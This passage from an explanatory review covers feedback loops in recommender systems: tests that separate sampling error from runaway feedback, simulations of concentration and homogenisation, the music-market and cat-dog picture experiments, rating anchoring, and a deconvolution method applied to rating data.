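The theorem gives the consequences of a given sequence ψ_t but no way to derive the sequence from users' behaviour, so in practice someone has to measure the errors over time. The experiments used no real data and kept p and s constant, which Veprikov and colleagues acknowledge is a strong simplification. The system in these experiments also only makes predictions and does not choose between options. The model can therefore explain why a loop's errors may disappear from the records, but not which option wins.

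*On the properties of the limit set* (Veprikov and Khritankov, 2025) extends the analysis to transformations of the feature space, the measurements a model uses to make predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the wider field, warns that the effects of a loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

### Tests that tell them apart

The most direct test is to choose recommendations at random for a small share of visitors. If the shop recommends A to some of them and B to others, it will find that A sells at 60% and B at 65%. About 1,500 visitors per product would usually be enough to detect this difference, but a one-point difference would take about 37,000. The shop must present both products in the same way, because showing B without a recommendation would only produce the 55% sales rate again.

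A random slice can still miss changes in taste if the people in it have already spent months with the old recommendations. It can also miss effects that appear only when everyone gets the new option, as in the example of the two countries. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which uses interventions to detect whether predictions change outcomes, suggests repeating the evaluation because the strength of the effect may change.

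A second test runs the system several times from the same starting data, in simulation or on separate groups of users. If different options win, and the differences do not fade as data accumulate, chance is determining the outcome. Agreement between the runs proves much less, because every run can reach the same bad result, as all the airline's histories did. In the patrol model, when two equally safe areas start with large but unequal records, almost every run ends near the same wrong split.

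Swapping the starting ranks can reveal error caused by runaway feedback. If the two patrol areas exchange their records, the split between them reverses, and if the shop recommends B first, it keeps recommending B. But swapping can't show which option is better, and it doesn't detect loops that reach the same result from any starting point. It can also make slow learning look like permanent lock-in, as with the patrol areas whose crime rates were 10% and 11%.

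| Case | Random slice | Repeated runs | Starting ranks swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy estimates, no inflation, all options still shown | The chosen option does worse than predicted | Estimates converge on the same values | No lasting effect |
| Shop that recommends A | B does better when recommended | A wins every time | B wins |
| Two equally safe patrol areas | Crime rates are equal | Nearly the same wrong split every time | The split reverses |
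| Airline with flexible customers | Flights with more protected seats earn more | The protection level falls every time | The protection level still falls |

For the airline, a random slice means setting different protection levels on a few flights and comparing total revenue. Comparing high-fare sales alone would confuse demand with the number of seats on offer. Swapping the ranks means starting from a low protection level instead of a high one.

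A single case can involve both kinds of error. Suppose the shop first tests A and B on 100 visitors each, without recommending either. A's true value is 50% and B's is 55%, but A comes out ahead about 24% of the time by chance. This is ordinary sampling error, and with 1,000 visitors each it would happen only about 1% of the time. But once the shop recommends A, A's measured value rises to 60% while B's stays at 55%, so collecting more of the same data cannot correct the mistake. The shop has to find out how B sells with a recommendation, whereas the airline could stop its spiral by correcting its model of how customers choose.

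## What simulated recommenders do

The shop and the patrol model have only two options each. Real recommenders handle thousands of items and offer different ones to different people, which makes exact results hard to derive, so researchers use simulations. A program creates artificial users, and the researchers repeatedly retrain a recommender on what those users choose. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) points out that real applications differ in too many ways at once to compare easily, while in a simulation researchers can change one factor and hold the rest fixed.

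### Measures of concentration

The most common measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items have the same share of consumption and close to 1 if one item has all of it. If k out of N items split all consumption equally, the coefficient is 1 − k/N. If one item has a share s and the others split the rest equally, it is s − 1/N. A high value does not by itself show that a recommender has come to offer only one option, because in a catalogue of 1,000 items, a coefficient of 0.95 can mean either that 50 items split all consumption equally or that a single item has about 95% of it.

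Catalogue coverage is the share of items the recommender offers to at least one user. The Jaccard index measures how alike two users are by dividing the number of items both have consumed by the number at least one has consumed. If two people have each watched ten films and five are the same, their index is 5/15, or one third. Researchers call a rise in this index homogenisation, which can happen without any single item becoming dominant.

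### Users who become more alike

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users, each with a fixed true value for every item. Users knew about 98% of an item's value in advance. At each step, every user took the item whose known value multiplied by n^(−0.8) was highest, where n is the item's position in the recommended list. An item in tenth place therefore needed more than 6.3 times the known value of the top item to be chosen over it. Nobody could take the same item twice, and ten new items arrived at every step.

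Each recommender used popularity, item content, social connections or matrix factorisation, which is also the method in the Facebook model. Chaney and colleagues compared them with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender that had access to all the true values. After ten start-up steps, the recommenders retrained on all past data at each of the next 90 steps. To measure homogenisation, the researchers paired each user with the user the recommender calculated to be most similar, then compared the pair's Jaccard index with the same pair's index under ideal recommendations.

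Averaged over ten runs, every recommender except the random one made these pairs more alike than the ideal recommender did. When the recommenders trained only once, after 50 steps, the pairs became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. This suggests that repeated retraining caused the lasting effect, although the two versions also differed in the length of the start-up phase. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the users who benefited least, and whose choices converged most, may have minority tastes that the recommenders' simplified descriptions fit poorly.

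How alike paired users become in the simulation depends on how researchers choose the pairs. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation and at first paired users by their true preferences, which changed one of its hundreds of lines of code. With these pairs, matrix factorisation and content filtering made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

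A likely reason is that an ideal recommender offers much the same items to people with the same tastes, so pairs chosen by taste overlap more under it than under a recommender that makes mistakes. If the recommender picks the pairs, they include people it wrongly considers alike, and it offers them the same items when the ideal recommender would not. Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable. Chaney and colleagues also tried random pairs, which avoid this problem, and again found more similarity than under ideal recommendations for every recommender except the random one. Their claim about the whole population is therefore better supported than their claim about close neighbours.

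### Popular items that become more popular

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, gave every user a list, and simulated the user's picks from it, with the probability of a pick falling exponentially with position. They then added the picks, with simulated ratings, to the data. They tested three algorithms. One recommended the most popular films the user had not yet seen, UserKNN relied on people with similar ratings, and BPR used a form of matrix factorisation. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three. Catalogue coverage fell, most clearly under BPR.

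Women made up 28% of the users and had given 25% of the ratings. Their recorded tastes moved further from where they started than men's did, and towards the average of the original population. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the simulation changes only the system's record of users' tastes, not their real preferences.

They also argue formally that if the data contain D ratings, and K new ratings go to films whose popularity averages θ more than that of the films already in the data, the average popularity rises by Kθ/(D + K). With a million existing ratings, 6,040 new ones and θ = 100, this is about 0.6 per round. The argument assumes that the recommender favours popular films in every round, so it describes how the bias accumulates but not why it exists.

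The simulated ratings may also be too high. The formula, as printed, multiplies the film's average rating by the standard deviation of the user's ratings, adds the user's average rating and some noise, and caps the result at 5. A user with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1 would give about 7 to a film that averages 3.5, which the cap would reduce to 5. Almost every film that users pick would then be rated 5. This could distort the results for UserKNN, but not for the other two algorithms, which ignore rating values.

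Concentration can grow without position effects. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, ran nine algorithms on four data sets for about 50 rounds, retraining each round and repeating everything five times. Their simulated users picked one item from a list of 30, with every item equally likely to be chosen. The Gini coefficient still rose in the long run in every case except NeuMF, a neural network, on the smallest data set.

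On data from the review site Epinions, the average popularity of the items that the algorithms recommended rose much faster than the roughly one rating per round that each item would have gained from random recommendations. But the overall change in concentration was sometimes modest. On the larger of two sets of film ratings, all the Gini coefficients stayed roughly between 0.64 and 0.72. Holzleitner and colleagues also gave every pick a rating of about 4 out of 5, so the recommender received high ratings for whatever it recommended.

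### Different winners in different runs

Burghardt and Lerman (2021), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, examined how far chance determines which items become popular. They call their method a teacher-student simulation. The teacher is a table of the true probabilities that each of 4,000 users accepts each of 200 items, and the student is a matrix factorisation model that tries to learn them. At each step, the recommender offers every user one item, records whether the user accepts it and retrains. It never offers the same item to the same user again. The probability of acceptance is

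β + (1 − β) × q,

where q measures how well the item suits the user and averages 0.25, and β is the chance that the user accepts an item regardless of its qualities. The student starts with a random 0.1% of all user-item pairs, or about four observations per item.

Burghardt and Lerman correlated each item's popularity after 100 steps under the greedy rule with the popularity it would have had if everyone had received every item, and with its popularity in other runs. Both correlations fell as β rose, so the same item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another. A larger β makes the items harder to tell apart. If q is 20% for one item and 30% for another, their chances of acceptance differ by ten percentage points when β is 0, but by only two when β is 0.8.

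When the recommender sometimes offered a random item, both correlations were much higher. Users also accepted more items at any given time, because the random offers made the student's predictions more accurate. This gain was very small when β varied randomly across user-item pairs.

Differences between runs can be attributed to luck only if users' tastes are the same in every run. Burghardt and Lerman generated new tastes for each run, but they report that keeping the tastes fixed did not significantly affect the results. The instability is temporary, because after 200 steps the recommender has offered every item to every user, and early luck in the recommendations no longer affects an item's total. On a real platform, where most people never see most items, an early lead could matter for longer.

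### Two years of simulated shopping

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 customers, with 1,561 product categories as the items. The simulated customers shopped on the same days as the real ones and bought the same number of items. For each purchase, a customer used the recommender with a probability called the adoption rate. If they used it, they drew from a list of 20 items, and items with higher scores were more likely to be drawn. Otherwise they chose from a set in which 40% of the items were generally popular, 40% were the customer's own past favourites and 20% were new to the customer.

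The researchers retrained seven algorithms every month for 24 months, at six adoption rates from 0 to 100%, with three runs of each. By the end, individual customers spread their purchases more evenly at higher adoption rates. From no adoption to full adoption, the average Gini coefficient of a customer's purchases fell by 11% under LightGCN and by 35% under NeuMF. But across all customers combined, most algorithms concentrated purchases on fewer products, and collective diversity fell by up to 28% (under LightGCN).

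At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and categories ranked 21st or lower stayed at their starting totals. The average Jaccard index between customers rose by 110%. NeuMF, which had made the most accurate predictions before the simulation began, kept collective concentration at about the same level as without recommendations and lowered the Jaccard index by up to 33%. With the same customers and the same monthly retraining, the choice of algorithm determined whether customers became more or less alike.

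Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) tested eight algorithms, with five runs each, on 1,021 Amazon customers with 1,448 items and on 366 users of the music site Last.fm with 9,254 artists. On the Amazon data, the SpectralCF algorithm raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In a sample of products, coffee sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while all the others lost sales, in one case 86%. The changes on Last.fm were much smaller. The top music gained almost no new listeners, and its extra plays came mainly from people who already listened to it.

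Some of the difference between algorithms on the Amazon data existed before the loop began. In the initial accuracy tests, SpectralCF's recommendations covered less than 2% of the catalogue, or about 25 items. DCN-V2 and BPR covered 4% and 7%, and the remaining five algorithms covered between 39% and 71%. Concentration rose most sharply with adoption under the three algorithms with the lowest coverage. A recommender that offers everyone the same 25 items will concentrate sales even if nobody retrains it. Separating this effect from runaway feedback would require a version of the simulation without retraining, like the one Chaney and colleagues ran.

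### Why variety seems to rise and then falls

The rise in individual variety with adoption seems to conflict with the fall over time that the 2026 study found. Some invented Gini coefficients show how both can be true:

| Adoption rate | Average customer at the start | Average customer after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The coefficient rises along each row, so variety falls over time at both adoption rates. In the last column, the coefficient is lower at the higher adoption rate, which means more variety, but in the simulations the adoption rate mainly changed the starting level. This is probably because independent choices rely heavily on a customer's past favourites, while the recommender's list spreads purchases over 20 items.

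Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what individuals consume. But variety fell at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where customers ignore recommendations, so the narrowing is hard to attribute to the recommender. Customers' independent choices also form a feedback loop, since past purchases and general popularity affect what a customer considers next.

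The measure may explain another part of the fall. It covers a customer's whole history and includes only items they have bought at least once. If a customer buys coffee every month, along with one product she has never bought before, her Gini coefficient is 0 after one month, 0.42 after a year and 0.46 after two years, although her habits have not changed. Someone who buys only coffee always scores 0, the score for perfect variety.

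A better test of the recommender's effect is whether variety falls faster when people follow recommendations more often. There is little sign of this for individuals, whose curves had similar shapes at all adoption rates. The evidence is stronger for collective concentration, which in the Amazon data at first rose faster at higher adoption rates. The rise then slowed, and concentration seemed to approach a limit.

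### Concentration without a single winner

None of these simulations ended with one option taking everything, and in most of them the rules made that almost impossible.

| Study | Limit on concentration | Does the model include true values? | What the recommender learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Each user takes an item only once | Yes | Choices that favour high positions |
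| Mansoury and colleagues | Each user adds a film only once | No | Picks that favour high positions, with high ratings |
| Burghardt and Lerman | Each user receives an item only once | Yes | Accurate responses, unevenly sampled |
| Holzleitner and colleagues | Users pick evenly from 30 items | No | A good rating for every pick |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2025 | Users draw from 20 items | No | Purchases that favour high scores |
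| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2026 | Users draw from 20 items | No | Purchases that favour high scores |

LightGCN offered all customers the same 20 categories, which is about as narrow as lists of 20 can get. With a list of one, the same behaviour would give every recommendation to the top seller, but the researchers did not test this. Burghardt and Lerman describe a similar case in theory. If the student uses only one number for each user and one for each item, it ranks the items in the same order for everybody, so at each step it offers everybody the same item. The random starting data largely determine which item comes first.

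Only two of the models make it possible to check whether the best item won. Chaney and colleagues measured how much value users received, but not whether the most popular items deserved their popularity. In the simulations by Burghardt and Lerman, the weak correlation between popularity and true appeal implies that worse items were often ahead of better ones halfway through. In both studies by Barlacchi and colleagues, an independent choice depends on an item's popularity, a bonus for rare items and random noise, so no product is better than another. Most of these studies also average over a few runs, which hides whether different items win each time.

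Burghardt and Lerman's simulated users responded to an item the same way whenever they received it, so the results were not inflated and uneven sampling alone produced the instability. The same was true of the Oakland patrol simulations. In the studies where a high position or score attracted more choices, inflated results and uneven sampling both contributed, and none of the researchers separated their effects. Jiang and colleagues simulated a third process, in which showing an item changed the user's interest in it.

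### How far the results depend on assumed behaviour

Winecoff and colleagues compare simulations of recommenders with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which a single preference about neighbours is enough to divide a town into separate groups. Schelling's town hardly resembles a real one, but the model shows that such a preference can be enough to cause segregation. Simulated recommenders similarly show that repeated training on users' choices can be enough to increase concentration, under the rules the researchers chose.

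Simulations cannot establish how often runaway feedback happens on real platforms, because that depends on quantities such as the adoption rate and the effect of position, which the researchers mostly set by hand or varied over a range. As an example of a model built for prediction, Winecoff and colleagues describe a working model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to test a proposed dam. The Corps adjusted it to match water flows measured in the real bay. The recommender simulations have no comparable check on how their simulated users respond to recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues took shopping days and basket sizes from real customers, but they note that their model leaves out prices, brand loyalty and the search for novelty, and that it needs testing against real data.

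Different assumptions about users can change the direction of the effect. Winecoff and colleagues discuss a 2020 simulation by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, in which users dislike risk and judge unfamiliar items by similar ones they have tried. Without recommendations, these users keep to a narrow range of items. Recommendations prevent this narrowing but also make users more alike. The models differ in so many other respects that Winecoff and colleagues could not tell which assumption caused the different results. They also needed months to reproduce the main results of two published simulations, even though both papers described their methods in detail.

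## Experiments with people

In the simulations, researchers mostly chose how strongly people would follow a ranking. Experiments with real participants can measure this. If researchers assign people to different rankings at random, any difference in behaviour beyond chance must come from the rankings.

### The same songs in eight worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website for American teenagers and young adults. One visitor in five saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started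 at zero.

The researchers ran this experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world. In the unsorted version, every visitor saw the songs in a different random order. In the sorted version, each world listed its songs by number of downloads, which made the page a simple popularity-based recommender. Visitors who saw no counts always got a random order. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives further figures and repeats the sorted version with new participants.

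| | Unsorted | Sorted | Sorted, new participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 | 2,930 |
| Worlds with download counts | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Gini coefficient with counts | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 | About the same as in the sorted version |
| Gini coefficient without counts | Below 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Listens that led to a download, with counts | 30% | 40% | 19% |
| Listens that led to a download, without counts | 29% | 38% | 14% |

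The counts changed what people listened to. In the unsorted version, a visitor had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the sorted version, these chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

Downloads were more concentrated in all sixteen worlds than among the visitors who saw no counts. In the unsorted version, the counts alone must have caused this, because the order was random for everyone. In the sorted version, the counts and the order could both have contributed. Comparing the two versions is less reliable, because the layout also changed from a grid to a single column. The share of women also rose from 36% to 74%, when the researchers recruited from other parts of the website. Salganik and colleagues doubt that the change in participants made much difference.

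No song came close to taking all the downloads in any of the sixteen worlds. The highest Gini coefficient was 0.56, which is what 48 songs would produce if 21 of them split all the downloads equally. The coefficients were fairly stable by the end, so more visitors would probably not have changed them much.

### How much was luck

To measure unpredictability, the researchers took the difference in a song's market share between each pair of worlds and averaged these differences. In the sorted version, each world had about 1,000 downloads, or 21 per song, so an average song's share would typically differ between two worlds by about half a percentage point by chance, even if nobody saw any counts. To estimate this chance difference, the researchers split the visitors who saw no counts into two random halves, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. In both versions, the worlds differed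 from one another more than the halves did.

Salganik and Watts found that sorting the songs seemed to increase unpredictability by about 50%. The p-value was about 0.06, so the evidence for this increase is weaker than the evidence that sorting made downloads more concentrated.

A song's market share among visitors who saw no download counts measures its true value, which Salganik and Watts call its appeal. This includes the appeal of the name, since people chose what to listen to by name. On average, songs with more appeal did better in the eight worlds. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that almost any other result was possible. Part of this scatter comes from error in measuring appeal, which in the sorted version is based on about 46 downloads per song, leaving a chance error of roughly 15% for a typical song.

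Averaging a song's rank over several worlds removes much of the luck. Songs' average ranks in the eight unsorted worlds had a correlation of 0.93 with their average ranks in the eight sorted ones. Someone who knew how much people liked each song could therefore have predicted its average success fairly well, but not its success in any one world. A real market has only one history, so this averaging isn't possible there.

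Salganik and Watts point out that the download counts gave each visitor useful information, but that visitors made the final counts less informative by acting on it. Following a crowd is sensible if the crowd knows more than you do, but these counts partly reflected earlier visitors following one another. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) concerns the same tendency in people who interact with bots, so other people need not be involved.

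### More listening or more liking?

A song can collect more downloads because more people listen to it or because its listeners like it more. Only the second would be an inflated result. The last two rows of the table suggest that in the original experiments the counts mainly affected listening. Among people who had listened to a song, the download rate was only one or two percentage points higher with counts than without. Even this difference may only mean that the counts led people to better songs.

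A recommender that ranked these songs by downloads per listen would therefore probably have avoided much of the distortion. But the averages could hide larger effects on individual songs, and the difference among the new participants was five points.

The new participants were older and more international, and had somewhat different tastes. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight original sorted worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Different songs did well, but downloads were about as concentrated as before. Unpredictability seemed lower. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because the new participants listened to 7.2 songs each in the worlds with counts, compared with 3.5 before, so good songs were less likely to escape notice. In the original experiments, at least half the participants listened to no more than one song.

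*Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) analyses a model in which each user looks at K items and picks the best. The chance of looking at the item with popularity rank r is proportional to r^(−α), so a larger α means a stronger bias towards popular items.

| Bias towards popular items | Number of items users must compare for the best to end up most popular |
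|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | Two |
| Mild (α above 0, up to 1) | Possibly very many |
| Strong (α above 1) | Usually a few |

Mild bias is the hardest case because, in a long list, few users look at both of any two items. The more popular one gains from being seen more often and rarely loses a direct comparison. With strong bias, many users see the same few items and can compare them, but the best item then takes over the market. If enough users take whatever is most popular, the other users' comparisons can't correct the ranking.

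### Turning the ranking upside down

A song in the music market could gain a false lead only by luck. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) created false leads deliberately in another music market, with 12,207 participants. They inverted the popularity ranking, so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa, and then let the market run.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the best songs eventually regained their popularity. This fits the earlier finding that the best songs rarely did badly. False popularity at the start can permanently change the order of songs with similar appeal, but a large difference in appeal can overcome it.

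The best songs could recover because they stayed on the page. Even a song at the bottom of the list got an occasional listener, and a larger share of listeners downloaded the good songs. The experiments therefore probably understate the risk of lock-in for recommenders that hide low-ranked items altogether, such as the shop with a single slot.

The experiments also used a fixed ranking rule, unlike commercial recommenders, so no model learned from the downloads. Everyone in a world saw the same download counts. As in the simulations, a model that learned individual tastes and retrained for months could either spread attention over more songs or narrow it. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews also matter.

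### Why three pictures can get more clicks than seventeen

Ranking by popularity can also favour an item because it has few competitors of its own kind. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) show in *The Few-get-richer* that when a list contains two classes of items, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sites, a class can attract more clicks in total if it contains fewer items.

The model has M₀ items in class 0 and M₁ in class 1. Some users prefer one class, some prefer the other, and the rest are indifferent. If position had no effect, a user would click each class 0 item with probability γ/M₀ and each class 1 item with probability (1 − γ)/M₁, where γ is the probability that the user chooses class 0. Moving an item up one place multiplies its chance of being clicked by β. The system sorts the items by total clicks after every visit.

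Suppose a list has 17 cat pictures above 3 dog pictures, and every user is indifferent between cats and dogs (γ = ½). Without the effect of position, each dog picture would get 16.7% of the clicks and each cat picture 2.9%. A dog picture directly below a cat picture therefore gets more clicks than the cat as long as β is less than 17/3. The dogs climb to the top three places, where their position brings them still more clicks. With β = 1.1, they get 70% of all clicks. If there were 17 dogs and 3 cats instead, the cats would take the top places and the dogs would get only 30%.

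The general condition, from the same comparison, is that the smaller class rises to the top if the larger class has more than β times as many items. Germano and colleagues prove this for cases where the users with a preference are few and evenly divided. In simulations, the smaller class still rose to the top even when seven times as many users preferred the larger class.

The outcome depends heavily on how indifferent users behave. Germano and colleagues describe them as clicking only according to rank, but the formula splits these users' clicks equally between the two classes before accounting for rank, which favours each item in the smaller class. If these users followed rank alone, the top three of 20 places would get 46% of their clicks with β = 1.22, the value the researchers estimated from their experiment. Three dog pictures in those places would then get slightly fewer clicks than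 the 17 pictures below them.

The experiment used pictures of cats and dogs because people could easily say which they preferred. The researchers recruited 786 people online and asked each whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither. Each person then chose one picture from a vertical list of 20, which initially had all the cats at the top. People could see only three or four pictures without scrolling. Some groups always saw the initial order, while in others the system sorted the pictures by clicks.

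| Dog pictures in the list | Dogs' share of clicks, fixed order | Dogs' share of clicks, sorted by clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% |

In the fixed order, the three dog pictures got far fewer clicks than the 17. Sorting by clicks reversed this. The model predicts that the dogs' share of clicks should keep rising as their number falls, but it was highest with eight dogs. Germano and colleagues attribute this to chance, because 65% of the people in that group were dog people. The comparison between three and 17 dogs does not have this problem, since 55% of each group were dog people.

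The evidence is still limited, because each sorted list had only one history of about 100 clicks, and early clicks influenced later ones. The music market had eight histories to compare. Germano and colleagues instead ran 1,000 simulations of each condition. With the same mix of people in every condition, the dogs averaged 75% of clicks with three pictures and 47% with 17. The model can therefore account for the results, but the simulations are not an independent test, because their parameters were estimated from the same experiment.

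Here a picture from a small class rises because people who want that class have few pictures to choose from. It need not be better than the others, and its success is not mainly due to luck. Germano and colleagues warn that banning some unreliable news sites could therefore increase the total traffic to the remaining unreliable sites, although their experiment did not test removing items.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

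Clicks and downloads mostly reflect what people notice, but a recommender can also influence star ratings, which people give when judging an item directly. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), users who saw a predicted rating tended to move their own rating towards it, whether or not the prediction was accurate, though they could also detect a system that manipulated its predictions. Cosley and colleagues point out that ratings influenced this way may be less useful for recommending items to others.

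Seeing a predicted rating can pull people's own ratings toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. To measure it, researchers can raise the predictions that some people see, lower those that others see, and compare their ratings. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) uses rating drift, which is the user's rating minus the system's original prediction. Because the original prediction is unaltered, a difference in average drift between randomly assigned groups shows how far the displayed predictions moved the ratings.

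Whether anchoring leads to runaway feedback depends on what the system displays. Suppose someone would rate a film q without seeing a prediction, but moves a fraction k of the way towards the displayed prediction p. Their rating is then

q + k(p − q).

If the system uses the average of the new ratings as its next prediction, the prediction's error is multiplied by k each round. With k = 0.3, a prediction that starts one star too high is 0.3 stars too high after one round and 0.09 after two. Anchoring slows the correction but does not prevent it, as long as people keep rating the film.

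The result is different if the system always displays a prediction that is higher than its own estimate. Suppose a shop adds δ stars to the prediction for whichever film it promotes. That film's estimate then settles at

q + kδ/(1 − k).

With k = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the estimate ends up 0.21 stars too high. As with the badge, the film keeps its place if this inflation exceeds its true disadvantage. A film that deserves 3.9 stars could stay ahead of one that deserves 4.1, but not one that deserves 4.2.

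In a large catalogue, a small shift in ratings can change the order. If the true ratings of 1,000 films were spread evenly between 2 and 4.5 stars, neighbouring films would be only 0.0025 stars apart, and inflating one film's rating by 0.21 stars would lift it about 85 places. That would not move a film from the middle of the ranking to the top, which would take more than a star.

### Recommending a film or just mentioning it

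A recommendation makes people aware of an item and also suggests that they will like it. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021), in *The Value of Recommender Systems*, designed a field experiment on the film site MovieLens to separate these effects. For each user, they randomly divided the films with the highest predicted ratings into sets, so that the sets were comparable before they received different treatments.

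Recommending films increased viewing by more than exposure alone did. People were also more likely to watch a film if they expected it to be good and were more certain of its quality, and a recommendation can affect both. Recommended films would therefore still have an advantage after dividing views by exposure, as the product with the badge did.

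## Evidence from recommenders in use

Studies of recommenders in use have found that some concentrate sales or attention on fewer items and others spread them more widely. None of the main studies found a system that came to offer everyone a single option. These studies are harder to interpret than the experiments with songs and pictures, because a company's records don't separate the recommender's influence from the effects of quality, advertising and people copying one another.

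### Working backwards from a table of ratings

Outsiders can often get a site's ratings, but not a record of what it recommended to whom. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) tried to estimate a recommender's influence from the ratings alone. Deconvolving a signal means recovering it from a version blurred by a known process, which here is the feedback loop.

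Their model treats the table of ratings as a sum of two parts: ratings users would have given anyway, and ratings that exist because users followed a recommendation. The recommender predicts how a user will rate a film from the user's ratings of similar films. Users accept some of these predictions, which then enter the table and affect the next ones. The calculation has five steps:

1. Subtract each user's average rating, and rescale each item's column of ratings to the same length.
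2. Replace the unknown pattern of accepted recommendations with a single number α between 0 and 1. The observed table is then the true table multiplied by I + αT + α²T² + …, where I is the identity matrix and T records how similar the true ratings of each pair of items are. Each term adds another round of the loop.
3. Assume that the terms shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite.
4. Use singular value decomposition, a standard method, to split the observed table into separate patterns of taste, each with a strength σ. One pattern might be a liking for both westerns and war films.
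5. Find the true strength of each pattern from σ_observed = σ_true / (1 − α × σ_true²), and rebuild the table.

With α = 1, the loop in this model turns true strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 into 0.10, 0.67 and 4.74. It hardly changes weak patterns but greatly exaggerates strong ones, and the last step reverses the exaggeration.

Sinha and colleagues scored real data by setting α to 1 and comparing each observed rating with its reconstructed value. Without feedback, the two values should be almost proportional, so the researchers fitted a straight line for each item and counted the ratings that differed from it by more than a set threshold.

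| Data | Ratings that the method marks as influenced |
|---|---|
| Jester, a joke-rating site (two data sets) | 4% and 5% |
| Music market, unsorted version | 11% |
| Music market, sorted version | 15% |
| Netflix | 27% |
| MovieLens, about 83,000 ratings | 28% |
| MovieLens, about 1 million ratings | 30% |
| MovieLens, about 10 million ratings | 38% |

The order is plausible. Jester had no recommender, and the sorted version of Salganik and colleagues' music market gave popularity more influence than the unsorted one. (Sinha and colleagues describe the unsorted version as having no download counts, but most of its visitors saw them.) Sinha and colleagues attribute the rise across the MovieLens data sets to influence that built up over time, and Netflix's lower score to a recommender that matched people's tastes better. Within the Netflix data, television series tended to have low scores,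 perhaps because they have their own followings. A recommender is more likely to suggest the first season of a series than the second, and the first season had the higher score in 31 of the 40 series with several seasons.

But the calculation uses only the ratings, so two sites with identical ratings would get identical scores even if one had never recommended anything. Widely shared tastes also produce strong patterns. Three sets of beer and wine ratings scored between 15% and 22%, compared with 12% for fine foods, and Sinha and colleagues suspect that a common feature, such as the age of a wine, is the cause. The method did identify the recommended items well in artificial data, where the researchers knew which they were, though it did less well when ratings were sparse.

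The assumptions also limit what the scores can show about runaway feedback. The method requires a finite sum, which rules out runaway feedback from the start, and Sinha and colleagues say that their assumptions keep the recommender from dominating. Rescaling every item to the same length removes differences in popularity, so the method could not detect that a recommender had doubled a film's audience. The "true" ratings include the influence of advertising and friends. Netflix's 27% is therefore an estimate of the share of ratings that fit a particular model of influence, and does not imply that a few films took over.

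### Popularity over time

In *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (2015), Zeng, Yeung and colleagues measured concentration by ranking items on Netflix, Amazon and MovieLens by popularity in different periods. On all three sites, the most popular items became relatively more popular over time and the long tail of obscure ones shrank.

All three sites had recommenders, so none can serve as a control. Growth in the catalogue could also explain part of the change. To compare years of different sizes, Zeng and colleagues multiplied each item's share of that year's activity by the number of active items. An item with a 1% share in a catalogue of 1,000 scores 10. If another 1,000 items are added and hardly sell, its score rises to nearly 20 although its share has barely changed.

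A simulation then modelled how a recommender could change the MovieLens and Netflix data. At each step, every user dropped their oldest film and picked a new one from a list of 20, with films higher on the list more likely to be picked. The recommender could be set to favour either popular or obscure films.

| | Gini coefficient in the original data | After favouring popular films | After favouring obscure films |
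|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Netflix | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Changing one parameter reversed the effect, so knowing that a site has a recommender is not enough to predict whether users' choices will become more concentrated or more even. The order of the settings also mattered. A recommender that favoured popular films could completely undo an even distribution, but one that favoured obscure films could only partly undo a concentrated one, because once a film had lost nearly all its users, the system had too little data left to recommend it.

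### The first fifteen ratings

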